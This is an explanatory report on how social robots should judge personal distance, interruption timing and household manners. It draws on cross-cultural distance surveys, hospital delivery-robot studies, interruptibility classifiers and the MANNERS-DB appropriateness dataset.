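People normally choose how far apart to stand without thinking about it, as *Keeping social distance in a classroom while interacting via a telepresence robot* points out. The questionnaire asked participants to estimate that distance consciously and represent it on a short line on a page. Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge that preferences on paper may differ from real choices. They add that the phrase "a close relationship" may have led people to choose a short distance, and that people who answer three similar questions in a row may adjust one answer to fit the others.

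Some evidence suggests that the marks are roughly right. *Physical distancing and the perception of interpersonal distance in the COVID-19 crisis* describes research that measured people's personal space when they met strangers and found a circle with a radius of about 1 metre, well within the range of the country averages.

Still, the distances people say they prefer can change quickly. *COVID-19 and social distancing* (Croy, Heller and colleagues, 2024) compared a large international survey from two years before the pandemic with another from May and June 2021. Preferred distances had grown by 54 per cent overall, with increases in every country and for every type of relationship. A change of that size, after little more than a year of illness and public health advice, could take the American average for strangers from 89 cm to 137 cm, close to Romania's average, the largest in the survey.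 A robot that relied on a table of national distances from 2013 would have been badly out of date by 2021, and some of the increase may since have reversed.

The participants in 2021 also reported touching other people more than before. Croy and colleagues did not expect this, and it is hard to explain if people simply wanted more space. People may have reported the distance they thought they should keep, while hugging their friends as much as ever. Both distance and touch were self-reported, so neither answer shows what people did.

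The COVID-19 pandemic may also have changed how people perceive distance. Givon-Benjio, Sokolover and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of interpersonal distance and social distancing before and during COVID-19 pandemic*, found that after the outbreak people judged others to be farther away than they really were. A distance that someone reports as one metre may therefore differ from an actual metre.

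The scale in the 2013 survey also stopped at 220 cm. Few people would want more distance than that in ordinary times, but *Contextual modulation of preferred social distance during the Covid-19 pandemic* reports an average preferred distance of 4.64 metres from an unknown person. Many of those people would have had to mark the end of the 2013 scale.

For robots, the biggest limitation may be that the question was about standing and talking. The answers are little help in judging how closely a stranger may pass in a corridor, which is what a delivery robot does all day. In conversation, people also feel uncomfortable when the other person stands too far away. If a reception robot stayed 3 metres from every guest to be safe, it would seem odd and guests would have to shout.

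### How well a country's average predicts one person

Country averages hide the differences between the people in each country. The usual measure of these is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. A later paper, *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System*, gives it for the 614 Croatians in the survey:

| Other person | Average | Standard deviation |
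|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 108.9 cm | 28.7 cm |
| Acquaintance | 89.6 cm | 24.1 cm |
| Close person | 76.2 cm | 23.8 cm |

If the answers follow a bell curve, the middle two-thirds of Croatians want strangers to stop between about 80 and 138 cm away. The national averages of 42 countries cover almost the same range, from Argentina at the low end to Romania at the high end.

A rough calculation shows how little the country tells a robot. When 42 values follow a bell curve, the gap between the lowest and the highest is usually about 4.4 standard deviations, so a gap of 60 cm implies a standard deviation of about 14 cm between countries. Suppose that people in every country vary as much as Croatians do. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, then splits as follows:

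14² ÷ (14² + 28.7²) ≈ 0.19

Differences between countries would account for about a fifth of the variation in how much distance people want from strangers, and differences between people in the same country would account for the rest. A robot with no information about a person would typically misjudge this distance by about 32 cm. Information about the person's country would reduce the error to about 29 cm.

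This estimate relies on the spread of answers within Croatia, and other countries may be more or less uniform. It also counts careless marks as individual differences. Some of the same Croatians would have answered differently a week later, so lasting differences between them are probably smaller than 29 cm. The country averages also contain errors, particularly those based on one site and fewer than a hundred people. The real share for countries could be somewhat above or below a fifth, but only very large errors would bring it to more than half.

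A hotel in Zagreb offers an example. It buys a robot that greets guests in the lobby, and the engineer wants to set where it stops. Suppose that all the guests are Croatians who treat the robot as they would a human stranger, which is a generous assumption, and that their preferences follow a bell curve with the average and spread in the table. The engineer considers three settings:

| Robot stops at | Reason for the setting | Guests who find it too close | Average gap between the setting and a guest's preference |
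|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | Average in Argentina | 84% | 34 cm |
| 109 cm | Average in Croatia | 50% | 23 cm |
| 146 cm | Far enough for nine guests in ten | 10% | 40 cm |

The Croatian average is clearly better than the Argentine one, so national figures are of some use. But it's still too close for half the guests, and it's more than 20 cm too close or too far for about half. The cautious setting is too close for few people, but it puts the robot farther away than the average in any of the 42 countries. A guest who would happily talk at 80 cm finds the robot almost twice as far away.

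An engineer choosing between these settings has to decide whether it is worse to crowd one guest or to seem distant to another, and can't settle that from the survey. Most people would probably say crowding is worse, which favours a setting above the average.

### Robots in front of people from different cultures

All these figures concern human strangers. Joosse and colleagues at the University of Twente surveyed 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina online about how a robot should approach a group of people. Participants preferred the robot to stay out of people's intimate zone, as they would expect a human to. Chinese participants considered a closer distance appropriate than American participants did, although Hall classed both cultures as noncontact. The survey shares the main weakness of the paper questionnaire, because participants judged a robot that was not in the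 room with them.

In *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots* (2013), Eresha, Häring and colleagues tested 12 Arab and 12 German participants with two real Nao robots, which are humanoids 56 cm tall. Half of each group were women. The robots were switched on but did not move or speak. The researchers expected the Arab participants to prefer shorter distances than the Germans.

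In one task, the participant imagined the robots having a friendly chat. One Nao was already in place, and the participant put the other where it seemed comfortable. In the other task, the participant was also part of the conversation, and chose a place for the second robot and then for themselves. The average distances, with standard deviations in brackets, were as follows:

| Distance | Arab participants | German participants |
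|---|---|---|
| Between two robots on their own | 40 cm (8) | 42 cm (8) |
| Between two robots talking with the participant | 60 cm (19) | 59 cm (18) |
| Between the participant and the robots | 66 cm (20) | 86 cm (26) |

The two groups arranged the robots in the same way but stood at different distances from them. People apparently apply their own habits to their distance from a robot, but don't expect two robots to follow those habits with each other. Eresha and colleagues suggest that neither group saw the robots as members of its own culture.

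The 20 cm gap between the groups is about as large as the spread within each group. If the distances again follow bell curves, a randomly chosen German participant would stand farther from the robots than a randomly chosen Arab participant about 73 per cent of the time. The evidence for the gap is also weaker than it looks. Eresha and colleagues analysed all the distances together and report a p-value below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in a hundred experiments. A simple comparison of the two averages, using the published figures and 12 people per group, gives a p-value of about 0.05.

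The researchers then applied this finding in a second experiment with mostly the same people. The Naos walked up to each participant and stopped at 65 cm in an "Arab" setting and 85 cm in a "German" one. The robots said hello and then spoke gibberish, so that the content of the conversation would not affect the ratings. Each group split evenly between the two settings. If people want a robot to follow their own culture's habits, the Arabs should have preferred the first setting and the Germans the second.

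Half of the participants did not notice that the distances differed. Several were too unsettled to care about the distance, because the robots talked nonsense and sometimes looked away when their face detection detected something in the background. Two German participants thought the robots were planning to attack them.

Among the people who did notice the difference, five out of six Arabs preferred the Arab setting. Four out of seven Germans preferred the German one, two preferred the other and one had no preference. Eresha and colleagues regard this as a tendency in the expected direction but accept that it doesn't confirm their hypothesis. The evidence is weak because they singled out this subgroup after seeing the overall result, and one or two different answers would have changed the pattern. The number of people who didn't notice the 20 cm difference is arguably more informative. It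 suggests that, at least for a small robot at a first meeting, an error as large as the whole gap between the groups may matter less than where the robot looks.

Labels such as "Arab", which covers more than twenty countries, are a further problem. The Arab participants stood closer to the robots than the Germans did, yet in the 42-country survey Saudis were among those who wanted the most space from strangers, far more than Germans wanted. The conflict may come from the choice of Arab countries, the difference between a friendly chat and a meeting with a stranger, or the tiny samples. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021) lends some support to the first explanation. It surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia about the roles, abilities and appearance they wanted in a robot, and found that preferences differed even between countries with similar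 cultural backgrounds. The survey was not about distance, but it is a reason not to use one "Arab" setting for all three Arab countries.

Together, Joosse's and Eresha's studies compare 205 participants from four named countries and one group identified only by a broad cultural label. This is far too little data to show how preferred distances from robots vary around the world.

### Why people in the same place differ

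Experience explains some of the differences between individuals. Leila Takayama and Caroline Pantofaru (2009) had 30 people walk up to a roughly human-sized robot, and also had the robot approach them until they told it to stop. People with experience of pets or robots let it come closer. Women also kept farther away when the robot's head pointed at their face, while men came nearer.

According to Eresha and colleagues' summary of Takayama and Pantofaru's experiment, it made no difference whether the person or the robot approached. Researchers who later tested robots of three heights did find a difference, so the question is open. Takayama and Pantofaru's participants, like those in the Hertfordshire trials, controlled the distance, so their choices are a poor guide for a robot that approaches uninvited.

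People's attitudes towards robots also seem to affect how close they want them to be. In Eresha's second experiment, participants completed a questionnaire about negative attitudes towards robots before they met the Naos. Arabs and Germans scored almost the same on average, 3.19 and 3.25. But regardless of culture, those who went on to prefer the closer setting had scored 2.75, against 3.68 for those who preferred the farther one. Eresha and colleagues conclude that personal factors have a very strong effect. That is a lot to claim from 24 people, though another study found the same pattern. In that study, 22 people approached a robot and let it approach them, and the distances they chose also varied with whether they had met a robot before and how much they disliked robots.

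In an experiment with 60 participants, Bilge Mutlu and Jonathan Mumm (2011) made a robot more or less likeable and varied how much it looked at people. Participants who disliked the robot moved farther away when it looked at them more, but those who liked it did not. A designer who adds eye contact to make a robot friendlier could therefore drive away people who already dislike it.

Experiments of this size can't reveal much about age or sex. The one with 22 people found no significant effect of either, but it could easily have missed a small one. If people vary around robots as much as Croatians vary around strangers, it would take nearly a thousand women and a thousand men to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3.7 cm difference between the sexes, the size found in the 42-country survey. If the effect is that small, ignoring it would matter little. The survey measured distances between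 people, so it can't show whether age matters more with robots. It may, since an older person who is unsteady on their feet has more to fear from a machine that could knock them over.

It would be a mistake to give robots a single personal-space setting for autistic people. Distances vary widely among them, according to Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Proxemics*, and social anxiety may explain a person's behaviour better than autism does. Two autistic residents of the same care home could want opposite things from its robot. Loneliness may also matter. *Loneliness predicts a preference for larger interpersonal distance within intimate space* found that lonelier people want more room between themselves and those closest to them. If this carries over to machines, companion robots may need to keep farther away from lonely owners, which their designers would not expect.

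Physical disability raises a more basic problem, because setting a single distance means assuming a standard body. The 2013 questionnaire showed two standing figures. A wheelchair's footrests stick out in front of the user, so where a robot stops depends on whether it measures to the nearest surface or to the user's face. A robot that is chest-high to a standing person may also be at eye level for a wheelchair user. A blind person can hear the motor but may not be able to tell whether the robot has stopped at 1 metre or is about to keep coming, and might prefer it to speak from farther away.

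The distance people keep from a robot also depends on its body. In the tests with three robot heights, height had a significant effect, and other experimenters found that it mattered whether a humanoid was sitting or standing. So the 66 and 86 cm that people kept from a pair of knee-high Naos may not apply to a humanoid as tall as a person.

Speed and angle of approach matter too, partly because they determine how long a person has to react. A robot 109 cm away takes more than three and a half seconds to reach someone at 0.3 metres per second, but only about one second at 1 metre per second. The person in the Zagreb lobby who accepts the slow robot at that distance might reasonably step back from the fast one.

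Researchers still study many of these questions without a robot present. Robophilosophy's *Interpersonal Distance Preferences in Human-Robot Interactions* describes a February 2025 paper in which Katharina Kühne and colleagues studied comfortable distances from social robots. The 66 participants did an online task in which they responded to some items and held back from responding to others. Such tasks may detect reactions that people don't put into words, but a picture on a screen poses no risk of collision. Recordings of pedestrians in several countries show how people actually behave, though mostly around other people.

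A better test would have each participant, across several countries, mark a distance on paper, meet a moving robot, and meet it again a month later. The repeat visit matters because Koay's participants in Hertfordshire let a robot come closer as the weeks passed, whereas a session in Eresha's first experiment lasted about ten minutes. The 20 cm difference between her Arab and German participants could reflect lasting differences in manners or just how people treat a robot they have just met.

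## When may a robot interrupt someone, and who disagrees about it?

In the broad sense, a robot interrupts people whenever it draws them away from what they are doing, even if it stops at a comfortable distance. A robot vacuum might drown out a phone call, and other robots might speak to someone who is busy, drive between two people talking, or ask to be let past. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) takes its title from such a request and sets out a method for studying delivery robots by walking along with them on busy pavements.

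The timing of an interruption matters because some points in a task are much easier to leave than others. *When2Talk* (2026) summarises research which found that people interrupted in the middle of an activity take longer, make more errors and feel more annoyed and anxious than people interrupted between tasks. A nurse who is asked a question while counting out tablets may have to start again, but if the robot waited half a minute for her to finish, the question would hardly disrupt her work at all.

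Timing is only part of what makes an interruption acceptable. Urgency can excuse a bad moment, as with the kitchen fire, and people put up with questions from a colleague that they would resent from a stranger. It also matters whether the person can refuse. Someone at a desk can ignore a robot's question, but someone who meets a robot on a pavement too narrow for both has to deal with it. Brown and Levinson's politeness formula adds up social distance, power and the size of the imposition, but has no separate term for what the listener is doing at the time or whether they can say no.

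### One robot on two wards

The best-known evidence that people disagree about robot interruptions comes from a single hospital. In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) used ethnographic data, gathered by observing and talking to people in their ordinary surroundings, to study how staff responded to TUG, an autonomous delivery robot. TUG was a box on wheels that carried supplies between wards and announced its arrival.

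Staff on the post-natal ward loved the TUG robot, and one called it "my buddy", according to Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague*, a blog post about the research. On the oncology ward, a member of the nursing staff told the robot to shut up because she was on the phone, and threatened to kick it in the camera if it said "TUG has arrived" again. Some of her colleagues kicked it. Others said they felt disrespected, and one complained that the robot lacked "the manners we teach our children".

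Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute the contrast to patients' needs, which shaped the work on each ward. Staff in the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions and thought the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. It also kept breaking down in their crowded, cluttered corridors. Boinot explains in *A robot as a co-worker* that the post-natal ward had fewer emergencies and less multitasking, and a maintenance worker was always there to load the linen.

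A single setting for the whole hospital, let alone one for the whole country, would therefore have been wrong for somebody. But it is less clear that the wards had different norms. Both may have shared the rule that nobody should interrupt urgent work for a routine delivery, and one ward may simply have had more urgent work. The complaint about the phone call fits this explanation. The study can't settle the matter, because the wards differed in patients, workload and layout all at once. The answer affects what an engineer should build. If the wards had different customs, the robot must learn each ward's customs. If they shared a rule, it needs to recognise when a nurse is busy, and one rule could serve the whole building. (Aethon, which makes TUG, was using the findings to improve its design by 2010, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*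 (2010).)

Recognising who is busy would not have been enough to prevent conflict in one Danish hospital basement, where robots hauled heavy carts for the kitchen staff. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) reports interviews with 26 employees there. The robots drove slowly, often in the middle of narrow hallways, and stopped whenever something came too close. This annoyed both the kitchen staff and the porters, who drove trucks through the same hallways. But the robots did no work for the porters, some of whom switched them off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. The kitchen staff then couldn't rely on the robots, and eight of the 16 kitchen staff interviewed did some of the robots' jobs themselves.

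People can also be more tolerant of a robot they find charming. A Norwegian hospital gave its transport robots a voice with a strong local accent and dialect, and *An automated box on wheels* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2021) describes the robots as pushy and a little rude, but fun. Sick children at the hospital's school went looking for them as an assignment. The robots weren't interrupting these children, however, so this is little evidence of how a nurse on the phone would react to the same voice.

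### How a robot estimates whether someone is free

Engineers use the word interruptibility for how open a person is to being interrupted at a given moment. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018), Banerjee, Silva and colleagues present what they describe as the first mobile robot that estimates interruptibility using only its own sensors. The work came from Sonia Chernova's group at Georgia Tech.

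The robot first detects a person with its camera. Software then extracts cues such as whether the person is looking at the robot, to the side or down, the angles of their elbows and shoulders, and nearby objects. A phone or a cup suggests a break, while the study's tablet, which displayed building instructions, suggests work. The software combines these cues into a list of numbers several times a second.

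To teach the system what the numbers mean, two of the researchers watched video from the robot's camera and labelled each moment as interruptible or not. They used these labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier, a latent-dynamic conditional random field, bases its output on a short sequence of moments rather than on each one alone. It also allows for a few hidden states that nobody has labelled, such as, perhaps, reaching for a part. The robot approached once the classifier had classified the person as interruptible for 2.5 seconds without a break.

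An earlier version had scored almost perfectly on recordings from a controlled kitchen. In pilot trials with more varied poses and tasks it managed an F1 score of only 0.79, and adding body pose helped to raise this to 0.87. The F1 score combines two kinds of mistake:

F1 = 2·TP ÷ (2·TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of free moments the robot recognises, FP the number of busy moments it mistakes for free ones, and FN the number of free moments it misses. Suppose a person is free at 100 moments. A robot that recognises 77 of them and never interrupts a busy person scores 154 ÷ 177, or 0.87. A robot that recognises all 100 but also interrupts at 30 busy moments scores 200 ÷ 230, also 0.87, though people would probably not consider the two equally polite.

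Banerjee and colleagues tested the system with 42 people aged 21 to 29, who built wooden structures and took breaks while the robot repeatedly came in to ask for help building its own. The robot interrupted a third of the participants at random times, a third at times selected by the classifier, and a third at times selected by a hidden human operator.

| | Random | Classifier | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
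| Interruptions that fell during building | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Average wait before approaching a busy person | 17 s | 46 s | 176 s |
| Average wait before approaching an idle person | 19 s | 10 s | 3 s |
| Median delay before a busy person began to help | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |
| Median rating for timing and considerateness | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The classifier made the robot seem more considerate, but despite an F1 score of 0.87, it closed only about a quarter of the gap between random timing and a human operator. This is probably because the robot judges the same person repeatedly. Someone can be busy for several minutes, and if the classifier is wrong for just 2.5 seconds of that time, the robot goes over.

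Participants finished about the same number of tasks in all three conditions. When the robot came at a bad time, they let it wait or ignored it. A factory manager who measured only output would see no reason to pay for better timing, even though the workers would notice the difference.

The labels are more questionable than the classifier. The two researchers agreed on them almost perfectly, with a consistency score of 0.97 out of 1, but they labeled an interruption appropriate if the person wasn't building anything, and it's easy to agree on whether someone is building. Most participants spent their breaks on a couch, and half of them used their phones, so the robot learned that a person resting with a phone is available, which many nurses on a break would dispute.

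The two human operators also disagreed about when to interrupt, despite identical instructions. One never interrupted a participant who was building. The other liked to approach just as people were finishing but sometimes arrived too early, so about 9 per cent of the interruptions came during building. Banerjee and colleagues attributed the difference to the operators' own social norms and attitudes. Participants rated the two operators' robots about the same, but with only about seven people per operator, the study could have missed a real difference. Participants responded faster to the first operator's robot, in 10 seconds rather than 21.

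### From approaching people to speaking up

More recent work has split the problem into narrower decisions. *When to Say "Hi"* (2025) covers the first seconds of a meeting. One classifier, trained on annotated video of real encounters, determines whether the robot should greet an approaching person, let the person speak first or wait until the situation is clearer. A second classifier picks the type of greeting. These people have already agreed to data collection and are walking up to the robot, so they are much easier to read than someone with their back turned. In *When2Talk*, a system in a car with passengers can explain an event immediately, later or not at all.

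In *Assistance Without Interruption*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set the strictest rule, that their robot helper must never interrupt. For example, while a person washes a tomato, the robot silently brings a knife to the counter. A language model wrote 2,000 household scenes for training, and three trained researchers checked them and marked when the robot should act and what it should do. The right answer was to do nothing in only 5 per cent of the scenes. The scenes are text only, and the human follows a fixed script. A real cook might prefer to fetch the knife herself, or might not want a robot carrying one behind her.

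In all this work on robots, someone other than the person interrupted supplies the labels. *When Should AI Chime In* (2026), a study of software agents in group chats, uses real, unscripted conversations and has the participants themselves judge when the agent should have spoken. Earlier tests usually marked one moment as correct, but this one accepts several, and it keeps lasting disagreements between participants as information instead of treating them as errors. A robot builder could do the same on a ward by asking the nurses who were interrupted. However, the chat results may not transfer, because a written message is easier to ignore than a voice in the room.

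### Replies in ten languages, and talking at the same time

No comparable body of research has tested robot interruptions across cultures, so the evidence on cultural differences comes mostly from human conversation. Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, found that people reply with very similar timing in ten languages from around the world, although anthropologists had reported large differences between cultures. Danish speakers were the slowest, with an average gap of about half a second, and Japanese speakers the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, according to National Geographic's *Pregnant pauses and rapid-fire*. Both were within about a quarter of a second of the average across the languages. In all ten, people took longer to give unhelpful or negative answers, such as "I don't know".

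Finding a word and preparing to say it takes more than 600 milliseconds, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, but the most common gap between speakers is about 200. People can reply this quickly only because they plan their answers while the other person is still talking. A robot that waits for silence before it starts working out a reply will therefore seem slow almost everywhere.

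Ten languages are still a small sample. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of the Australian Aboriginal language Garrwa, cites an average gap of 0.75 seconds between question and answer, about 1.5 times the longest average in the ten-language study. About half of the silences in the Garrwa recordings lasted more than 0.9 seconds. The study advises caution because the methods differed and the 0.75-second average is based on 62 questions. But a robot that takes half a second of silence to mean that nobody wants to speak would probably cut in before many Garrwa speakers had begun to answer.

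People whose timing differs only slightly can still interpret an interruption very differently. In *When is an overlap not an interruption* (1983), the American linguist Deborah Tannen proposed that speakers differ in when they expect people to talk at the same time, what they mean by it and how they take it, and that many regard it as cooperative. *Don't Just Sit There*, an essay on the same theme, calls this a "high-involvement" style, in which people talk along with a speaker to show that they are listening eagerly. On this view, the overlap becomes an interruption only if the first speaker stops. A speaker used to a different style will stop, and will then feel interrupted by someone who meant to encourage them.

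A fast reply can cause the same trouble even when the speakers don't overlap. Tannen's *New York Jewish Conversational Style* opens with a woman asking a man how often his acting group works. He asks whether she means rehearsals or performances, and she answers "Both" so abruptly that he compares it to a bullet and asks if her aggressiveness ended her marriage.

Turning this into an ethnic setting for robots would be a mistake, because some Jews don't talk this way and some non-Jews do, as the Jewish Journal notes in an article on Tannen's work. Katherine Hilton at Stanford played people the same recordings of two speakers talking at once while agreeing with each other. Some listeners found the conversation engaged and friendly, while others heard any simultaneous talk as rude, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researcher examines how people perceive interruptions in conversation*.

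People even disagree about whether norms on interrupting are cultural. One woman who heard a tape of Tannen explaining conversational styles objected that not interrupting "is not so much culture as it is manners". She was applying her own standard to everybody, as designers do when they build their own idea of an interruption into a robot.

The labels used to train or test a robot can reflect the researchers' own norms about interruption. In *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025), people interrupted a robot 121 times. The research team classified 92 of these interruptions as disruptive, including 42 in which the person asked for the robot's opinion. A high-involvement speaker who breaks in to ask for an opinion may well be showing interest. The robot's software identified the intent of interruptions with about 89 per cent accuracy, measured by agreement with the team's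 labels.

The timing results support using a short gap as a starting point when someone has asked the robot a question, and adjusting it locally. They don't show when a robot may break into a conversation it isn't part of, because Stivers and colleagues measured answers to questions, and a person who asks a question has invited someone to speak. They also don't cover a robot that needs to get past someone. Tannen's work suggests that a robot shouldn't treat every overlap as a demand to be quiet. It gives much weaker support for having the robot talk over people, since listeners who take overlap from a friend as enthusiasm may not hear it that way from a machine, and may think it is malfunctioning.

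### The warning that never came

A robot can avoid unwanted interruptions by never starting an interaction, but then it will also never warn anyone. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent for group conversations and notes that the agent can disrupt people by speaking or miss a chance to help them by staying silent. *When May I Help You* (2026) compares two ways for a robot to work with two people in an escape room: waiting until they address it, or listening all the time and speaking up unprompted.

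A simple calculation shows how the two errors trade off. Let p be the chance that the person needs the message, c the cost of an unwanted interruption, and L the loss if a needed message never comes. Ignoring the disturbance that even a welcome warning causes, speaking costs (1 − p)·c on average and silence costs p·L. The robot should speak when

p > c ÷ (c + L)

If the message is about a linen delivery, missing it might be about as bad as a needless interruption, so the robot should speak only if there is more than a 50 per cent chance that someone needs to know. If the message is about a drug that a patient needs immediately, missing it might be 99 times as bad as a needless interruption, so a 1 per cent chance is enough. (These values are invented.) If the oncology ward minds interruptions three times as much as the post-natal ward, its threshold for the linen rises from 50 to 75 per cent,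 but its threshold for the drug rises only from 1 to about 3 per cent. The wards' disagreement therefore matters much more for routine announcements than for emergencies.

Deciding when a robot may interrupt is harder in emergency medicine, where an unwanted interruption can harm a patient but so can staying silent. Emergency department staff are interrupted as often as once every six minutes, which raises the risk of errors, according to a study from Laurel Riek's laboratory at the University of California, San Diego. In *Help or Hindrance* (2025), a robot reminded people in a simulated medical procedure to give epinephrine (adrenaline) and told them which drawer held their supplies. In the pilot study, a hidden operator triggered the reminders at fixed intervals, so the robot did not have to judge when the team needed one.

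Robots that learn from complaints will probably speak less and less. Nurses can complain when "TUG has arrived" interrupts a phone call, but they may not know when the robot has failed to warn them of something. Zhang and colleagues' measures don't capture missing warnings either. They cover how often the robot picks the labelled action, how many steps it saves the person and whether the household task gets done. A robot that noticed a child reaching for the knife and kept quiet would score no worse, provided the tomato was sliced in the end. On a ward, the patient may suffer most from a missing warning, but a survey of the nurses would not include the patient's opinion of the robot.

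## How is a model taught appropriateness from people's ratings?

Robots that learn when to interrupt usually learn from labels supplied by a handful of researchers. Teaching a robot manners more generally takes far more labels, because vacuuming, serving drinks and moving furniture each have their own rules. Researchers often collect these labels by showing people pictures of a scene and asking them to rate how appropriate a robot's actions would be. Tjomsland and colleagues did this in 2022 for MANNERS-DB, the dataset behind *Mind Your Manners!* They knew of no earlier work on predicting the appropriateness of household actions, and later models, including one from August 2026, build on their work. They had to decide what to include at each stage of building the dataset, and a model trained on it can learn only the norms that remain after those decisions.

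### From a living room to a score

Tjomsland and colleagues built a living room in Unity, a program for making video games, and used a script to fill it with people, children, animals and a Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot about as tall as a child. The script varied the number of people, where they stood and which way they faced. It sampled these values evenly, so a room with nine people should have been about as common as an empty one. The script produced 1,000 still images, and the researchers used 750 of them to train and test their models.

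In some images, a circle around the robot marked the area where it would work, and in others, an arrow marked the direction. Both versions included seven actions: vacuuming, mopping, and carrying warm food, cold food, drinks, small objects or big objects such as chairs. The circle images also included picking things up, and the arrow images included starting a conversation. Counting each version separately, there were 16 actions.

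About 15 people rated each image through a crowdsourcing platform, a website where many workers do small tasks. They gave each of the eight actions a score from 1 to 5 and wrote their reasons. They also had to answer a check question about whether the scene contained an animal or a child.

The network that learns from these ratings never receives the picture. It receives 29 numbers that describe it:

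| Subject | What the numbers record |
|---|---|
| The robot's task | Circle or arrow, and the circle's radius |
| Who is there | Numbers of people, children and animals, and how many people are on the sofa |
| Distance | How far the robot is from the three closest people, the closest child, an animal and a group |
| Direction | Where the three closest people are, and whether they and the robot face each other |
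| Groups | Number of members, radius, and whether the robot is inside or facing the group |
| Sound | Whether music is playing |

These features suit the theories of Hall and Kendon. They let the network learn that vacuuming is worse 1 metre from somebody than 4 metres away, or that a robot shouldn't mop in the middle of a group. But a group's radius never exceeds 1 metre. If the radius is the distance from the middle of the group to its members, two people chatting 3 metres apart can't count as a group. The network then couldn't distinguish a robot vacuuming between them from one vacuuming between two people who aren't interacting.

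### What the numbers leave out

None of the 29 numbers records how the people are related, who owns the home, what time it is or what culture the household belongs to. The network is a function f of its inputs x, so it has to give the same scores to any two situations with the same numbers:

if x = x′, then f(x) = f(x′)

Suppose a household would rate vacuuming 4 at noon and 1 at nine in the evening, with the same people in the same places. If half the ratings came from each time, the network's best prediction would be 2.5, which is wrong at both times, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help.

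The annotators didn't know the time either, or whether the man by the sofa was the owner or a plumber. They had to guess such details, presumably from living rooms they knew. A rule about guests can therefore still affect the scores if most annotators see a crowded living room and assume that it's a party. But the network cannot detect when that assumption is false, so a robot that used it would behave at a wake as it would at a party.

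The ratings can't reflect norms from other settings, because every scene takes place in the same modern apartment, which came from a ready-made package of 3D models. No feature could record that a family was eating or praying on the floor. The list of actions also has gaps. Annotators could rate vacuuming or starting a conversation, but not asking whether now is a good time to vacuum or coming back in an hour, as a considerate cleaner probably would.

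Tjomsland and colleagues describe their annotators only as a varied group of English speakers. People speak English in Lagos, Mumbai and Glasgow, so a buyer can't tell from this description which cultures' manners the network learned. The task excluded anyone who couldn't do it in English. The check question shouldn't exclude any particular norms, because it only tests whether people are looking at the picture. Someone answering it at random would be right about half the time.

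The written reasons contain information that the scores lack. One annotator justified cleaning an empty room by writing "Noise is not a problem, since the room is empty". A robot could apply this reasoning elsewhere, for example by not vacuuming while a baby is asleep next door. The 2022 network used only the scores, so it could learn that empty rooms go with high scores for vacuuming, but not that noise was the reason.

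### How the network learns

The 29 inputs feed 800 hidden units, each of which combines them using its own set of weights. The hidden units feed 32 outputs, two for each action. One output is the predicted score and the other is an estimate of how much the ratings will vary. With one weight per connection and one constant per unit, this comes to

29 × 800 + 800 + 800 × 32 + 32 = 49,632

adjustable numbers. Tjomsland and colleagues trained two versions. In the simple network, each weight is a single number. In the Bayesian network, each weight is a bell curve with its own centre and width, which represents how sure the network is of that weight.

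Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. For one rating of one action, the main part of the Bayesian network's loss is

(y − ŷ)² ÷ (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where y is the person's rating, ŷ is the predicted score and σ² is the predicted variance. A wrong prediction costs less if the network also predicted a large variance, but predicting a large variance has a cost of its own, so the network can't use it to excuse every mistake. Suppose five people rate vacuuming in the same scene at 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The average loss is lowest when ŷ is 2, their mean, and σ² is 0.4, their variance. The network thus learns to predict a crowd's average and how widely its members spread around it. A further part of the loss keeps the bell curves close to the shape that the researchers assumed at the start.

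To score a new scene, the Bayesian network draws a value for every weight from its bell curve, makes a prediction, and repeats this 100 times. The total uncertainty is then

variance of the 100 predicted scores + average of the 100 predicted σ²

The variance of the predicted scores is the epistemic uncertainty, which should be large when the network was trained on few similar scenes. The average σ² is the aleatoric uncertainty, which should be large when people's ratings differ. For example, two draws with predicted scores of 2 and 3, each with a σ² of 0.8, give an epistemic uncertainty of 0.25 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.8.

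The evidence that these measures work is stronger for epistemic uncertainty than for aleatoric uncertainty. In the researchers' example scenes, epistemic uncertainty was higher for an empty room and for a room with music, each of which appears in only about a tenth of the data. Tjomsland and colleagues say that their annotators agreed too closely to test aleatoric uncertainty properly, although they agreed much less about carrying food and drinks than about vacuuming. So for seven of the actions, the researchers changed every rating to 1 in half of the dataset and to 5 in the other half, and they left the eighth action's ratings unchanged. In the example they show, the predicted uncertainty followed the variance of the altered labels. This shows that the network can detect extreme, artificial disagreement, but ordinary disagreements about manners are subtler.

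Neither measure would show that a robot had moved to a place with different manners. A living room in Amman with four adults, a child and no music would give the network 29 ordinary numbers, so its epistemic uncertainty would be low. The aleatoric uncertainty reflects only how much the original annotators differed, and they may have differed about manners or just pictured different times of day.

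### How accurate the predictions are

Tjomsland and colleagues measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and rating. Averaged over the 16 actions, the RMSE was 0.463 for the simple network and 0.480 for the Bayesian one, or about half a point on the five-point scale. The Bayesian network therefore provided estimates of uncertainty but was no more accurate.

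An error of half a point matters for borderline actions. Suppose a robot goes ahead whenever the predicted score is above 3, and the simple network predicts 3.2. If the network's errors follow a bell curve, there is about a one in three chance that the crowd's score is below 3.

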